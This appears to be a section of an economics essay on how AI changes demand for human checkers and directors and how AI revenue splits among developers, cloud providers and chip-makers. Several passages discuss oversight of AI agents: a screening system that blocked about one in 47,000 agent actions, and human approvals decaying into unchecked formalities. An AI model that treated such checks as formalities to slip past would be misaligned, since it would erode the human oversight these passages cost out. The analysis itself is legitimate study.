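Suppose AI produces 1,000 pieces of work with 50 errors, and a firm believes that its AI checker finds 90% of errors. If the two systems' errors were independent, only 5 would remain. But if 30 of the 50 are of a kind that neither system can detect, the checker finds 18 of the other 20, and 32 errors remain. The firm sees 18 errors, infers that there were 20 and believes that only 2 are left.

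The real error rate in the work that passed is 3.3%, just high enough to justify a $30 human check when an error costs $1,000. The firm thinks the rate is 0.2%, so it sends the work out without the check.

The AI check was still worth having, since it prevented $18,000 in losses and might have cost a few dollars. The firm's mistake was to trust the 90% figure. If people checked a random sample of 300 pieces that had passed, they would find about ten errors, while the firm expected none or one. The sample would cost $9,000, and the same size would be enough for a million pieces. Sampling would measure the error rate but miss most of the errors, so it offers little protection where a single error could be disastrous.

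The paper assumes that correlated errors are a large problem but doesn't measure them. An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some evidence that they are and some that they aren't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI researched each sentence on the web up to 50 times and took a majority vote, and the size of the majority was used to measure its confidence.

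| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI was a better checker than the people, but repeating the check did not remove its errors. If its errors had been independent between attempts, the majority vote of even an AI that was right only 70% of the time would have been wrong on fewer than 1% of the sentences. This AI was wrong on 12%, so many of its attempts must have failed in the same way.

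People were useful because they made different errors from the AI. They were right on 71% of the 280 doubtful sentences, compared with 61% for the AI, a net gain of about 30 correct sentences. At the speeds reported in the paper, the checking took roughly 60 to 110 hours, or two to four hours for each additional correct answer. It is worth paying for if an error costs more than a few hours' wages.

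When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence, they tended to follow it even where it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and evidence, they improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong.

People working alone improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people worse at checking. The participants came from an online recruitment service and were not professional fact-checkers, so the figures may not apply to lawyers or engineers. But they did get better at checking by doing it, and the experience formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves this out. The missing junior loop may therefore do less damage than the model predicts.

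### Why the cost of checking is not fixed

The cost of checking can change, and treating it as fixed is the most common mistake in this step. The paper allows for this cost to fall through monitoring tools, better records and tamper-proof logs of what an AI did. MIT Sloan's press release for the paper, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), states that the time a person needs to check AI work is "fixed by biology", but biology only limits how fast a person can read, not how much they have to read.

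Suppose a firm's lawyers now spend 15 minutes on each of 10,000 AI reviews a year, or 2,500 hours. If the number of reviews grows to a million and nothing else changes, the firm needs 250,000 hours, the work of about 125 lawyers. But if AI picks out the 5% of reviews that need a person, and better evidence cuts each check to five minutes, the firm needs about 4,200 hours, the work of two lawyers. A forecast based on today's checking time would then overstate the demand for lawyers about 60-fold.

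The cost of checking can also rise. As AI improves, the remaining errors may be harder to find, and each check may take longer or miss more of them. Suppose the error rate is still 5%, but a check now takes twice as long, costs $60 and finds every error. With $1,000 at stake, the check would cost more than the $50 expected loss it prevents, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Firms would then hire fewer checkers, even though AI was no more reliable than before.

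A human check also has to improve the result. In the DeepMind experiment, people added value because they were better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. If AI became better than people on those sentences, replacing its answers with theirs would lower accuracy, and the firm would have no reason to pay people to check at any wage.

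## Test whether direction can be handed to AI

As with checking, a firm will pay a person to set goals, choose between options or answer for the result only if the person improves the outcome or someone insists on a person. Even then, the work may need very few people. Testing any directing role therefore means asking whether AI can do it, whether anyone insists that a person do it, and how many people it takes.

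People can still direct a machine when nobody is paid to do it. Many buildings used to employ lift operators, but now passengers press the buttons and choose the floors themselves.

### Control as a job

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing percentage of jobs will consist of controlling AI. They point to factories, where much of the work is now monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more of their work specifying tasks, because stating exactly what you want takes a lot of effort, as anyone who has outsourced software knows. They think market forces will drive most of this change, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

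Controlling machines can make up a growing percentage of jobs and still employ few people. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 control machines. After automation it has 150, of whom 120 control machines. Control has risen from 10% of the jobs to 80%, but only 20 more people do it, and the factory has 850 fewer jobs overall.

The forecast also depends on whether people who use AI can do better than AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it. They make an exception for chess, where a person paired with a computer "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but they think few real tasks are like that. If many decisions turn out to be like chess, people could control AI completely and still add nothing to its choices.

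### AI that chooses the next step

A doctor diagnosing a patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. Microsoft tested AI on these decisions in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model held each patient's file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the AI asked for it. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has existing AI models act as a panel of doctors who agree on the next question or test.

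EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, while doctors got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The emergency result is more relevant to ordinary work, because generalists normally refer the hardest cases to specialists, and the study did not include specialist teams. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

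The Microsoft study is good evidence that AI can choose the next step towards a fixed goal. It did not test whether AI can choose the goal, or decide whether a patient would want a risky treatment. It was also a simulation, and medical AI can do much worse in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses. Microsoft plans to test its system, MAI-DxO, with patients at a Boston hospital.

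### AI that leads research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March and adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work, so people still supervised what it led.

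The figure combines many kinds of decision, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) examines more closely. The company collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

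Since Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, these numbers overstate how well AI does against researchers overall. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because it compares models with each other on the same moments.

Anthropic also gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

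Anthropic concludes that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It suspects that AI may eventually acquire this "research taste", as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. Most progress in AI comes from small steps that need little research taste, so AI could contribute to it even without that ability. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its product as capable, though its essay also describes the trend as a danger.

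### What a person adds to the AI

Comparing a person who has AI with the same AI alone would help show what the person's direction is worth. Many studies instead compare people who have AI with people who don't.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in making decisions, while the combination did better at creating content.

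*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the results of combining people with AI depended most on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The experiments varied widely, and most used systems older and simpler than today's.

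More recent studies differ on whether people add anything to what AI can do alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, AI improved their diagnoses, but the AI alone scored at least as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors hardly benefited from AI that was much better than they were. People did add something in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where they answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The first row of the table is an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026).

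| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement task from the earlier experiments | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people alone |
| Answering questions | Just over a third | 81.7% | About three quarters, choosing the better AI for each question |

In the 70-clinician trial, the difference between the AI alone and the clinicians with AI was small enough to be chance.

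Suppose each correct decision is worth $1,000. In the first row, a firm that already has the AI loses $40 per decision by adding a person, before paying any wage. The person can still appear valuable, because people with AI are right 14 percentage points more often than people alone. In the last row, the person adds about $67 per decision, which is the most a firm would pay for the help.

Law provides another favourable case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied requests for court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI generally did better than reviewers or the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

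People can therefore still improve on AI when they make different mistakes from it and can tell when to overrule it. Such cases would be rarer with human-level AI, though a person might still know something nobody has told the AI.

### Knowing what people want and having the right to decide

Predicting what someone wants does not give an AI the right to decide for them. Even if an AI is 95% sure that the owner of a company would sell it for $50 million, the owner still has to agree before the company is sold. Similarly, a patient has to consent to surgery even if everyone knows what the patient will say.

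This right protects human control, but holding it doesn't earn anyone a wage. The owner earns the $50 million by owning the company, and the patient earns nothing for consenting. Professionals earn money by advising people who hold such rights on their choices, and AI can compete for that work. An investor might pay an adviser $10,000 a year to recommend investments. If an AI gives equally good recommendations for $100, the investor keeps the same authority, but the adviser loses a client.

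The owner can also decide in advance by telling an AI to accept any offer above $50 million from a buyer who promises to keep the staff. The sale then needs no further human decision.

An AI can't always predict what its owner wants, because people sometimes discover what they want only by considering the options. An AI that asked good questions could also help with this, and it would need no one's time but the owner's.

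Some people, such as judges, ministers and company directors, earn a salary for holding authority. Laws and organisations determine how many of these posts exist, and one person in such a post can have authority over a great deal of AI work.

### Where the law requires a person

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess who can borrow money. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The main start date was August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most of these uses. The duties can therefore have had little effect on pay or hiring so far.

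The Act generally does not require a person to approve every decision. A bank could have AI assess a million loan applications and employ a small team to monitor the results. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule can require little work. If a system produces 10,000 matches a year and each checker spends five minutes on each one, the checks take about 1,700 hours a year, or about one full-time job.

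Professional licences can create more work because they often require a licensed person for each case. If only a doctor may prescribe a drug, each prescription needs a doctor, however good the AI is. As with signatures on contract reviews, the doctor's fee depends on how many other people may prescribe it.

Liability gives firms another reason to want a person's name on a document. But a high fee for taking the blame may not mean high pay. Suppose a lawyer charges $110 to sign an AI-written report, and each report has a 0.1% chance of leading to a $100,000 claim. Insurance then costs at least $100 per signature. A lawyer who signs 2,000 reports a year collects $220,000 but keeps at most $20,000. The insurer, or a firm with enough capital to cover the claims itself, receives the rest.

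### When a signature becomes a formality

A signature may be valuable because the signer catches mistakes, or only because a rule requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who must approve every AI action will usually end up approving them without checking, or that a less safe competitor that doesn't require approval will win the business.

Experiments suggest that people check less as AI gets better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and chose worse candidates than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Even experts follow bad advice in their own field, as radiologists did in a 2023 experiment with false AI suggestions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, only 7.7% of people's final answers differed from both AI answers. But the reviewers of default judgments caught most of the AI's errors,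 so a required review can be more than a formality.

A signature that is only a formality can still pay well if few people are allowed to give it. But it takes so little time that each signer can do many more. Suppose clients need a million signatures a year and each lawyer can spend 1,500 hours a year signing. The work would occupy 56 lawyers at five minutes per signature, but only six at 30 seconds. If 100 lawyers hold the licence, there are already more than enough at five minutes per signature. Careless signing makes the surplus much larger, and competition will push the fee down.

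Company directors are a precedent, because the law required each company to have one but this did not create a separate job at each company. A British government review in the late 1990s estimated that the roughly 600 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 directorships, or 25 per resident.

A regulator could prevent this by limiting how many cases one person may sign. With a limit of 1,500 signatures a year, the million signatures would require 667 lawyers. If only 100 lawyers were licensed, the limit could let them charge very high fees, whether or not they improved the result.

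### How many directors the work needs

Where people remain in charge, the number of directors is

directors needed = AI agents at work / agents per director.

Suppose 1,000 people each direct 10 agents. Better tools then let each person direct 100 agents, and demand for the agents' work grows fivefold.

| Agents per director | Agents at work | Directors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
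| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |

Demand has grown fivefold, but half the directors have lost their jobs. Demand would have to grow tenfold for all of them to stay employed. If AI systems also learn to manage other AI systems, each extra layer of management can multiply the number of agents per person. One person could direct 1,000 agents through ten AI managers with 100 agents each, and demand would then have to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone in work.

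Whether demand can grow that much depends partly on the price of compute. Suppose a task costs $10 in direction and $10 in compute. If each director handles ten times as many agents for the same pay, direction falls to $1, but the task still costs $11. To keep the same number of directors employed, a price drop from $20 to $11 would have to make buyers want ten times as much work, which is unlikely in most markets. If compute also becomes 13 times cheaper, the task costs about $1.77, and a tenfold rise in demand is much more plausible. Cheaper compute could therefore protect directors' jobs, even though it threatens the people who carry out the tasks.

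Anthropic expects the number of agents per person to grow very large. It writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that if efficiency keeps compounding, the same company could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. These figures are projections. If each person did the work of 100 and buyers wanted only five times as much work, 95% of the jobs would disappear.

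Anthropic's current operations suggest how little human time control may need. According to the Reuters report on Claude, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform in August. A screening system checked every action before it went ahead. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000.

Approving the billion decisions at one second each would have taken people 278,000 hours, or the full time of about 1,850 people. Reviewing only the blocked actions, at ten minutes each, would take about 3,500 hours, or 24 people. These times per decision are hypothetical, and staff also have to set goals, investigate failures and find what the screening missed. But even if all this work took ten times as long as the reviews alone, 240 people would be supervising 30,000 agents.

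Even if someone must decide, it does not follow that many people will earn a good living by deciding. A single person could be in charge. If the work does need many people, they will be well paid only if few others can do it.

The number of people who decide what to do could still grow if AI made it cheap to start a company, because a thousand small firms need more people to set their goals than one large firm does. Many of these people would be owners, though, and their income would depend on whether their firm had a valuable opportunity. Others would be customers, who tell an AI what they want but earn nothing for it.

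### More people who can direct

AI can also help people direct by suggesting goals, explaining the options and warning of mistakes, so people who lack the experience can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people could direct well without AI, and employers needed all of them. With AI, 10,000 people can do it, but employers need only the 500 in the example. Those 500 will then earn little more than they could in their next-best job.

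The best directors lose part of their advantage as well. Suppose an ordinary director makes the right decision 60% of the time and an excellent one 80%, and AI advice raises these rates to 88% and 90%. If a right decision is worth $1,000, the excellent director's advantage falls from $200 per decision to $20. In the bicycle model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, better tools widen the gap, but those tools only help people carry out improvements. Tools that improve judgement itself can close the gap.

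A small advantage can be worth a lot when one person's decisions affect a huge amount of work. If a director's agents produce $1 billion of value a year, choices that raise that by 1% add $10 million. Rival firms might bid the director's pay up to nearly that much, as they do for some chief executives today. Pay could be that high because so few other people would have the job. If AI advice cut the advantage to 0.01%, it would be worth $100,000 a year. In both cases, most of the $1 billion would go to other people.

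## Follow the payment from buyer to chip-maker

When a director earns $10 million from agents that produce $1 billion of value, the rest goes to buyers or to the chain of companies that supply the AI. A buyer pays an application firm for a service such as contract review, the application firm pays a model developer, and the developer pays a cloud provider for time in its data centres. The cloud provider buys chips from a chip-maker and power from an energy supplier. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, runs data centres and designs chips.

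| Place in the chain | Main source of bargaining power |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Can go to another supplier or do the work in-house |
| Application firm | Has its customers' trust and its own specialised data |
| Model developer | Has a model that rivals cannot match |
| Cloud provider | Has room in its data centres when others are full, and existing contracts with business customers |
| Chip-maker | Has designs and software that take rivals years to copy |
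| Energy supplier | Can deliver power where data centres need it |

A company in the chain can't get more than the others would lose by replacing it. Suppose the best model's work on a task is worth $100 to the buyer and the next-best model's is worth $90. The best model's developer can then charge up to $10 more than its rival. If the two models were equally good, competition would leave both developers with little more than their costs, however useful the models were.

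### One task in four markets

Suppose a task is worth $100 to its buyer. A professional used to do it for $60, which left the buyer $40 better off. AI now does it for $1 of compute, including electricity, and the application firm and developer have no other costs.

If several equally good suppliers compete, the price falls to about $1 and the buyer keeps $99, which is $59 more than before. But the trade seems to have shrunk to almost nothing, because revenue per task has dropped from $60 to $1.

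If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge just under $60, because above that the buyer would go back to the professional. If the professional would accept $25 rather than lose the job, the limit falls to $25. But if the professionals have retired or retrained, the developer can charge almost the full $100, and the buyer ends up worse off than before AI.

In a chip shortage, the price of compute depends on what else people want the chips for. Suppose there is enough compute for a million tasks a month. Buyers want 600,000 tasks like this one and a million other tasks for which AI is worth only $10 each. Compute for one task then costs $10, because at any lower price buyers would want more compute than there is. If there is enough compute for only 500,000 tasks, buyers of the more valuable task have to outbid each other, and the price rises to $60.

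| | Competing suppliers | Single developer | Mild chip shortage | Severe chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $1 | $60 | $10 | $60 |
| Buyer's gain | $99 | $40 | $90 | $40 |
| Developer's rent | $0 | $59 | $0 | $0 |
| Rent from scarce chips | $0 | $0 | $9 | $59 |

The rent from scarce chips goes to whoever controls them when the price rises. A cloud provider that already owns chips collects it at first, and the chip-maker collects it on new chips by charging more. A developer with a long contract for compute at $1 keeps the rent until the contract ends. If there is only one developer and one chip-maker, each needs the other, so they have to bargain over the $59.

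Electricity can become scarce too. If it accounts for 10 cents of a $1 task and its price doubles, the task costs $1.10. But if chips sit idle because a region lacks the power to run them, much of the rent goes to whoever can supply that power.

### What innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. The rest goes mainly to buyers, through lower prices. His 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the analysis to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value.

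The figure is low because innovators capture only about 7% of the gain at first, and their profits then shrink by about 20% a year as others copy or overtake them. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 every year from now on. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 in total. At a discount rate of 9%, which treats $109 next year as worth $100 now, the innovator's income is worth $26 today and society's savings are worth $1,211. The innovator's share is therefore about 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's figure.

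Using AI instead of the professional saves $59 on the $100 task. If AI companies kept 2.2% of that saving, they would earn about $1.30 per task above their costs.

AI companies might keep more of the value they create than past innovators did. Rivals can often take apart a new machine and copy it, but an AI developer can keep a model on its own servers and charge for every use. Few companies can afford to train a leading model. Developers could also use their AI to pursue valuable projects themselves, or ask for a share of the results. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, describes several steps in this direction. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licences and payment by outcome for scientific uses, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company.

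So far, partners seem to keep much of the value from such projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. Ginkgo now sells a product from this work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

AI developers may also keep less of the payment because their products go out of date so quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can switch between many companies' models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of spending halved within twelve weeks and fell 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

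Income fell much less than these shares, because total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. The typical leading model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than at the start. A developer also carries know-how into its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this know-how loses 39% to 50% of its value a year, which is still about 2 to 2.5 times Nordhaus's 20%.

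Even a monopolist gains less if its share of the savings falls quickly. Suppose a developer at first keeps all the savings from its AI, and its share then halves every year. At the same 9% discount rate, it would capture about 15% of the total value. That would be seven times Nordhaus's figure, but buyers would still get most of the gain. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most. Even on OpenRouter, the pace varies by use. Leading models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but none of their share of translation.

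### Where the money goes now

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blames compute it bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term deals. Matching employees' donations to charity cost another $2 billion, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

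Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on. It had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in about 93% of the revenue.

The table shows where each $100 that Anthropic and Nvidia take in goes. The Anthropic figures cover the first half of 2026 and come from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The Nvidia figures come from the company's latest quarterly results.

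| Per $100 of revenue | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Producing what customers bought | $15 | $25 |
| Research and running the company | $60 for research computing alone | $8 |
| What remains | $25, before staff and other costs | $67 in operating profit |

The first row, which leaves out research, makes Anthropic seem the more profitable company. Serving its customers cost $15 per $100 of revenue, which matches the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But a developer that stopped doing research would soon have nothing competitive to sell. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 75% to 86% of what developers invest in new models only replaces the value that older models have lost, so much of the research budget is closer to a running cost than to an investment in growth.

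Most of this money goes to cloud providers, which can earn from a developer in several ways. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. By these figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI. Cloud providers also collect commissions on sales through their online marketplaces. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces, and Peterson estimates that they kept about 16% of those sales.

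Nvidia's profit for one quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's entire revenue, but this doesn't show that Nvidia takes most of what people pay for AI. Cloud providers and investors buy chips now because they expect people to pay for AI later. If those customers don't come, the cloud providers and investors will bear the loss, since Nvidia will already have been paid.

Developers carry some of that risk too. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

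### Competition among developers

Economists often measure competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and five equal companies score 2,000 (5 × 20²). Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the index for sales of access to AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to nearly five. Buyers have more choice, but the market is still concentrated.

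Some of the new competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with enough chips can run it. If several cloud providers run the same model, competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of compute. Open-weight models can also hold down prices without winning many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a believable threat to switch is enough to hold down the prices of closed models, which developers keep to themselves.

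Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the share of text passing through OpenRouter that came from closed models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. The total volume of text grew so much that the amount from these models still rose almost fortyfold.

The four companies could still receive most of the money even with a minority of the volume. A 2025 study that Taboga cites found that closed models cost around six times as much as open ones. If the four companies' models cost six times as much as all the others in July 2026, their 23% of the text would bring in about 64% of the spending. Their share of the profit would be lower, because part of the higher price pays for compute.

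Buyers evidently don't treat models as interchangeable, which may explain why they pay so much more. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. Cheap models may be worse, so we can't infer from this what would happen if one developer raised its price. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly replaced older Sonnet models, while two Google models attracted new use.

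Taboga argues that customers pay for a whole service. A bank or hospital wants a supplier that protects its data, keeps the system running and accepts legal liability, and a downloaded model includes none of this. Running a model for many customers also takes a lot of compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity and it temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

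Customers also have to rebuild and retest their systems when they change models. Suppose a firm spends $5 million a year on one model and a rival offers an equally good one for $3 million. If switching costs $1 million, the firm recovers the money in six months. If it costs $10 million, the firm needs five years, which is a long time in a market where a better model may appear within weeks. In that case, the current developer can charge the extra $2 million a year and keep the customer.

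High bills make switching models worth the effort. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the head of another company calling the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's slower growth that quarter partly to rivals' better models.

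Developers therefore have some market power, but they have to keep spending to hold on to it.

### Power in chips

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that lasting rents will go to model developers rather than to owners of chips. Nvidia's results do not fit that assumption yet. The company keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, although some of its largest customers also design chips. Developers are paying extra to get compute at short notice, as they would in the chip-shortage example.

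That assumption is about the future, though, and large profits give others a reason to increase supply. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. More chips should ease the shortage unless demand for AI grows as fast. Nvidia expects its margin after production costs to slip to 71–72% next quarter, a small change so far.

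Nvidia also depends on a few large buyers. Companies that run huge data centres accounted for $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. If their own chips became good enough, these companies could bargain with Nvidia for lower prices even if they used few of those chips, much as open-weight models help buyers bargain with AI developers.

### Whether firms that use AI keep the savings

A firm that cuts its costs with AI keeps the savings only while its competitors can't do the same. If one law firm can spend $1 on a task that normally sells for $60, it can charge just under $60 and keep almost $59. Once its competitors buy the same AI, the price falls towards $1. Since developers sell their models to almost anyone, a firm that wants a lasting advantage needs something else, such as data that others lack.

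Even a firm without competitors may pass on part of the savings to attract more customers. Suppose 100 clients value a task at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the task costs a law firm $60, the firm earns most by charging $80, and if the cost falls to $1, the best price falls to $50.50. Clients get half of the $59 saving on each task, and the firm's profit still rises about sixfold because it earns more per task and serves more clients.

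Application firms could lose from cheaper AI. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a developer that sells to two competing application firms, such as makers of rival legal assistants. The firms pay the developer to train its model further on their own specialised data. In this setup, cheaper compute always raises the developer's profit and final customers' gains, but it can reduce the application firms' profits.

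For example, once further training becomes cheap enough, two competing application firms might each spend $10 million on it to avoid falling behind. If their products improve equally, neither firm wins customers from the other. Customers get better products, the developer receives $20 million, and each firm may be $10 million worse off. Qian and colleagues present only a theory, and real firms could avoid this outcome if their products were different enough.

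The firm's clients can also pass savings on to others. When a law firm lowers its fees, a manufacturer that hires it saves money, but may have to lower its own prices because its competitors are saving too. The savings are passed on until they reach consumers or the owner of something that others can't copy, such as a well-placed shop or the only company for sale in its market. Clients are already demanding that law firms share their savings from AI.

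### Why revenue and valuation mislead

A company's revenue and stock-market value both differ from the value it has captured, though people often confuse them. Revenue includes money that the company passes on to suppliers. Suppose a buyer pays an application firm $10 for the $100 task. The application firm pays the developer $7, the developer pays the cloud provider $4, and the cloud provider spends $3 on chips.

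| | Revenue | Left after paying the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $10 | $3 |
| Developer | $7 | $3 |
| Cloud provider | $4 | $1 |
| Chip-maker | $3 | $3 |
| Total | $24 | $10 |

The companies report $24 of revenue between them, although the buyer paid only $10. Only part of that $10 is rent, because it also has to cover staff, buildings and a normal return for investors. The largest gain is the buyer's $90, which doesn't appear in any company's revenue.

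Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson calculated how much revenue the companies would need to justify those valuations. If investors want a 15% return and the companies can eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, the companies need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year in ten years' time. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, $733 billion is enough. About three quarters of the value in the first calculation comes from money the companies would earn more than ten years from now.

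In that first case, each company would need to produce at least $330 billion in cash a year by then. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four, is $261 billion. Investors who paid these prices may also have expected income from other businesses, such as a share in new drugs.

Reported profits and losses can also be misleading when a company's valuation is rising. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes had become more valuable, which accountants treat as a cost.

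Shareholders can also lose from news that is good for buyers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to need far less compute than its rivals. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, as investors feared that customers would need fewer chips. If they had been right, AI would have become cheaper for buyers while the chip-maker earned less. Instead, people used far more AI, and Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

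## Compare the forecast with wages and employment

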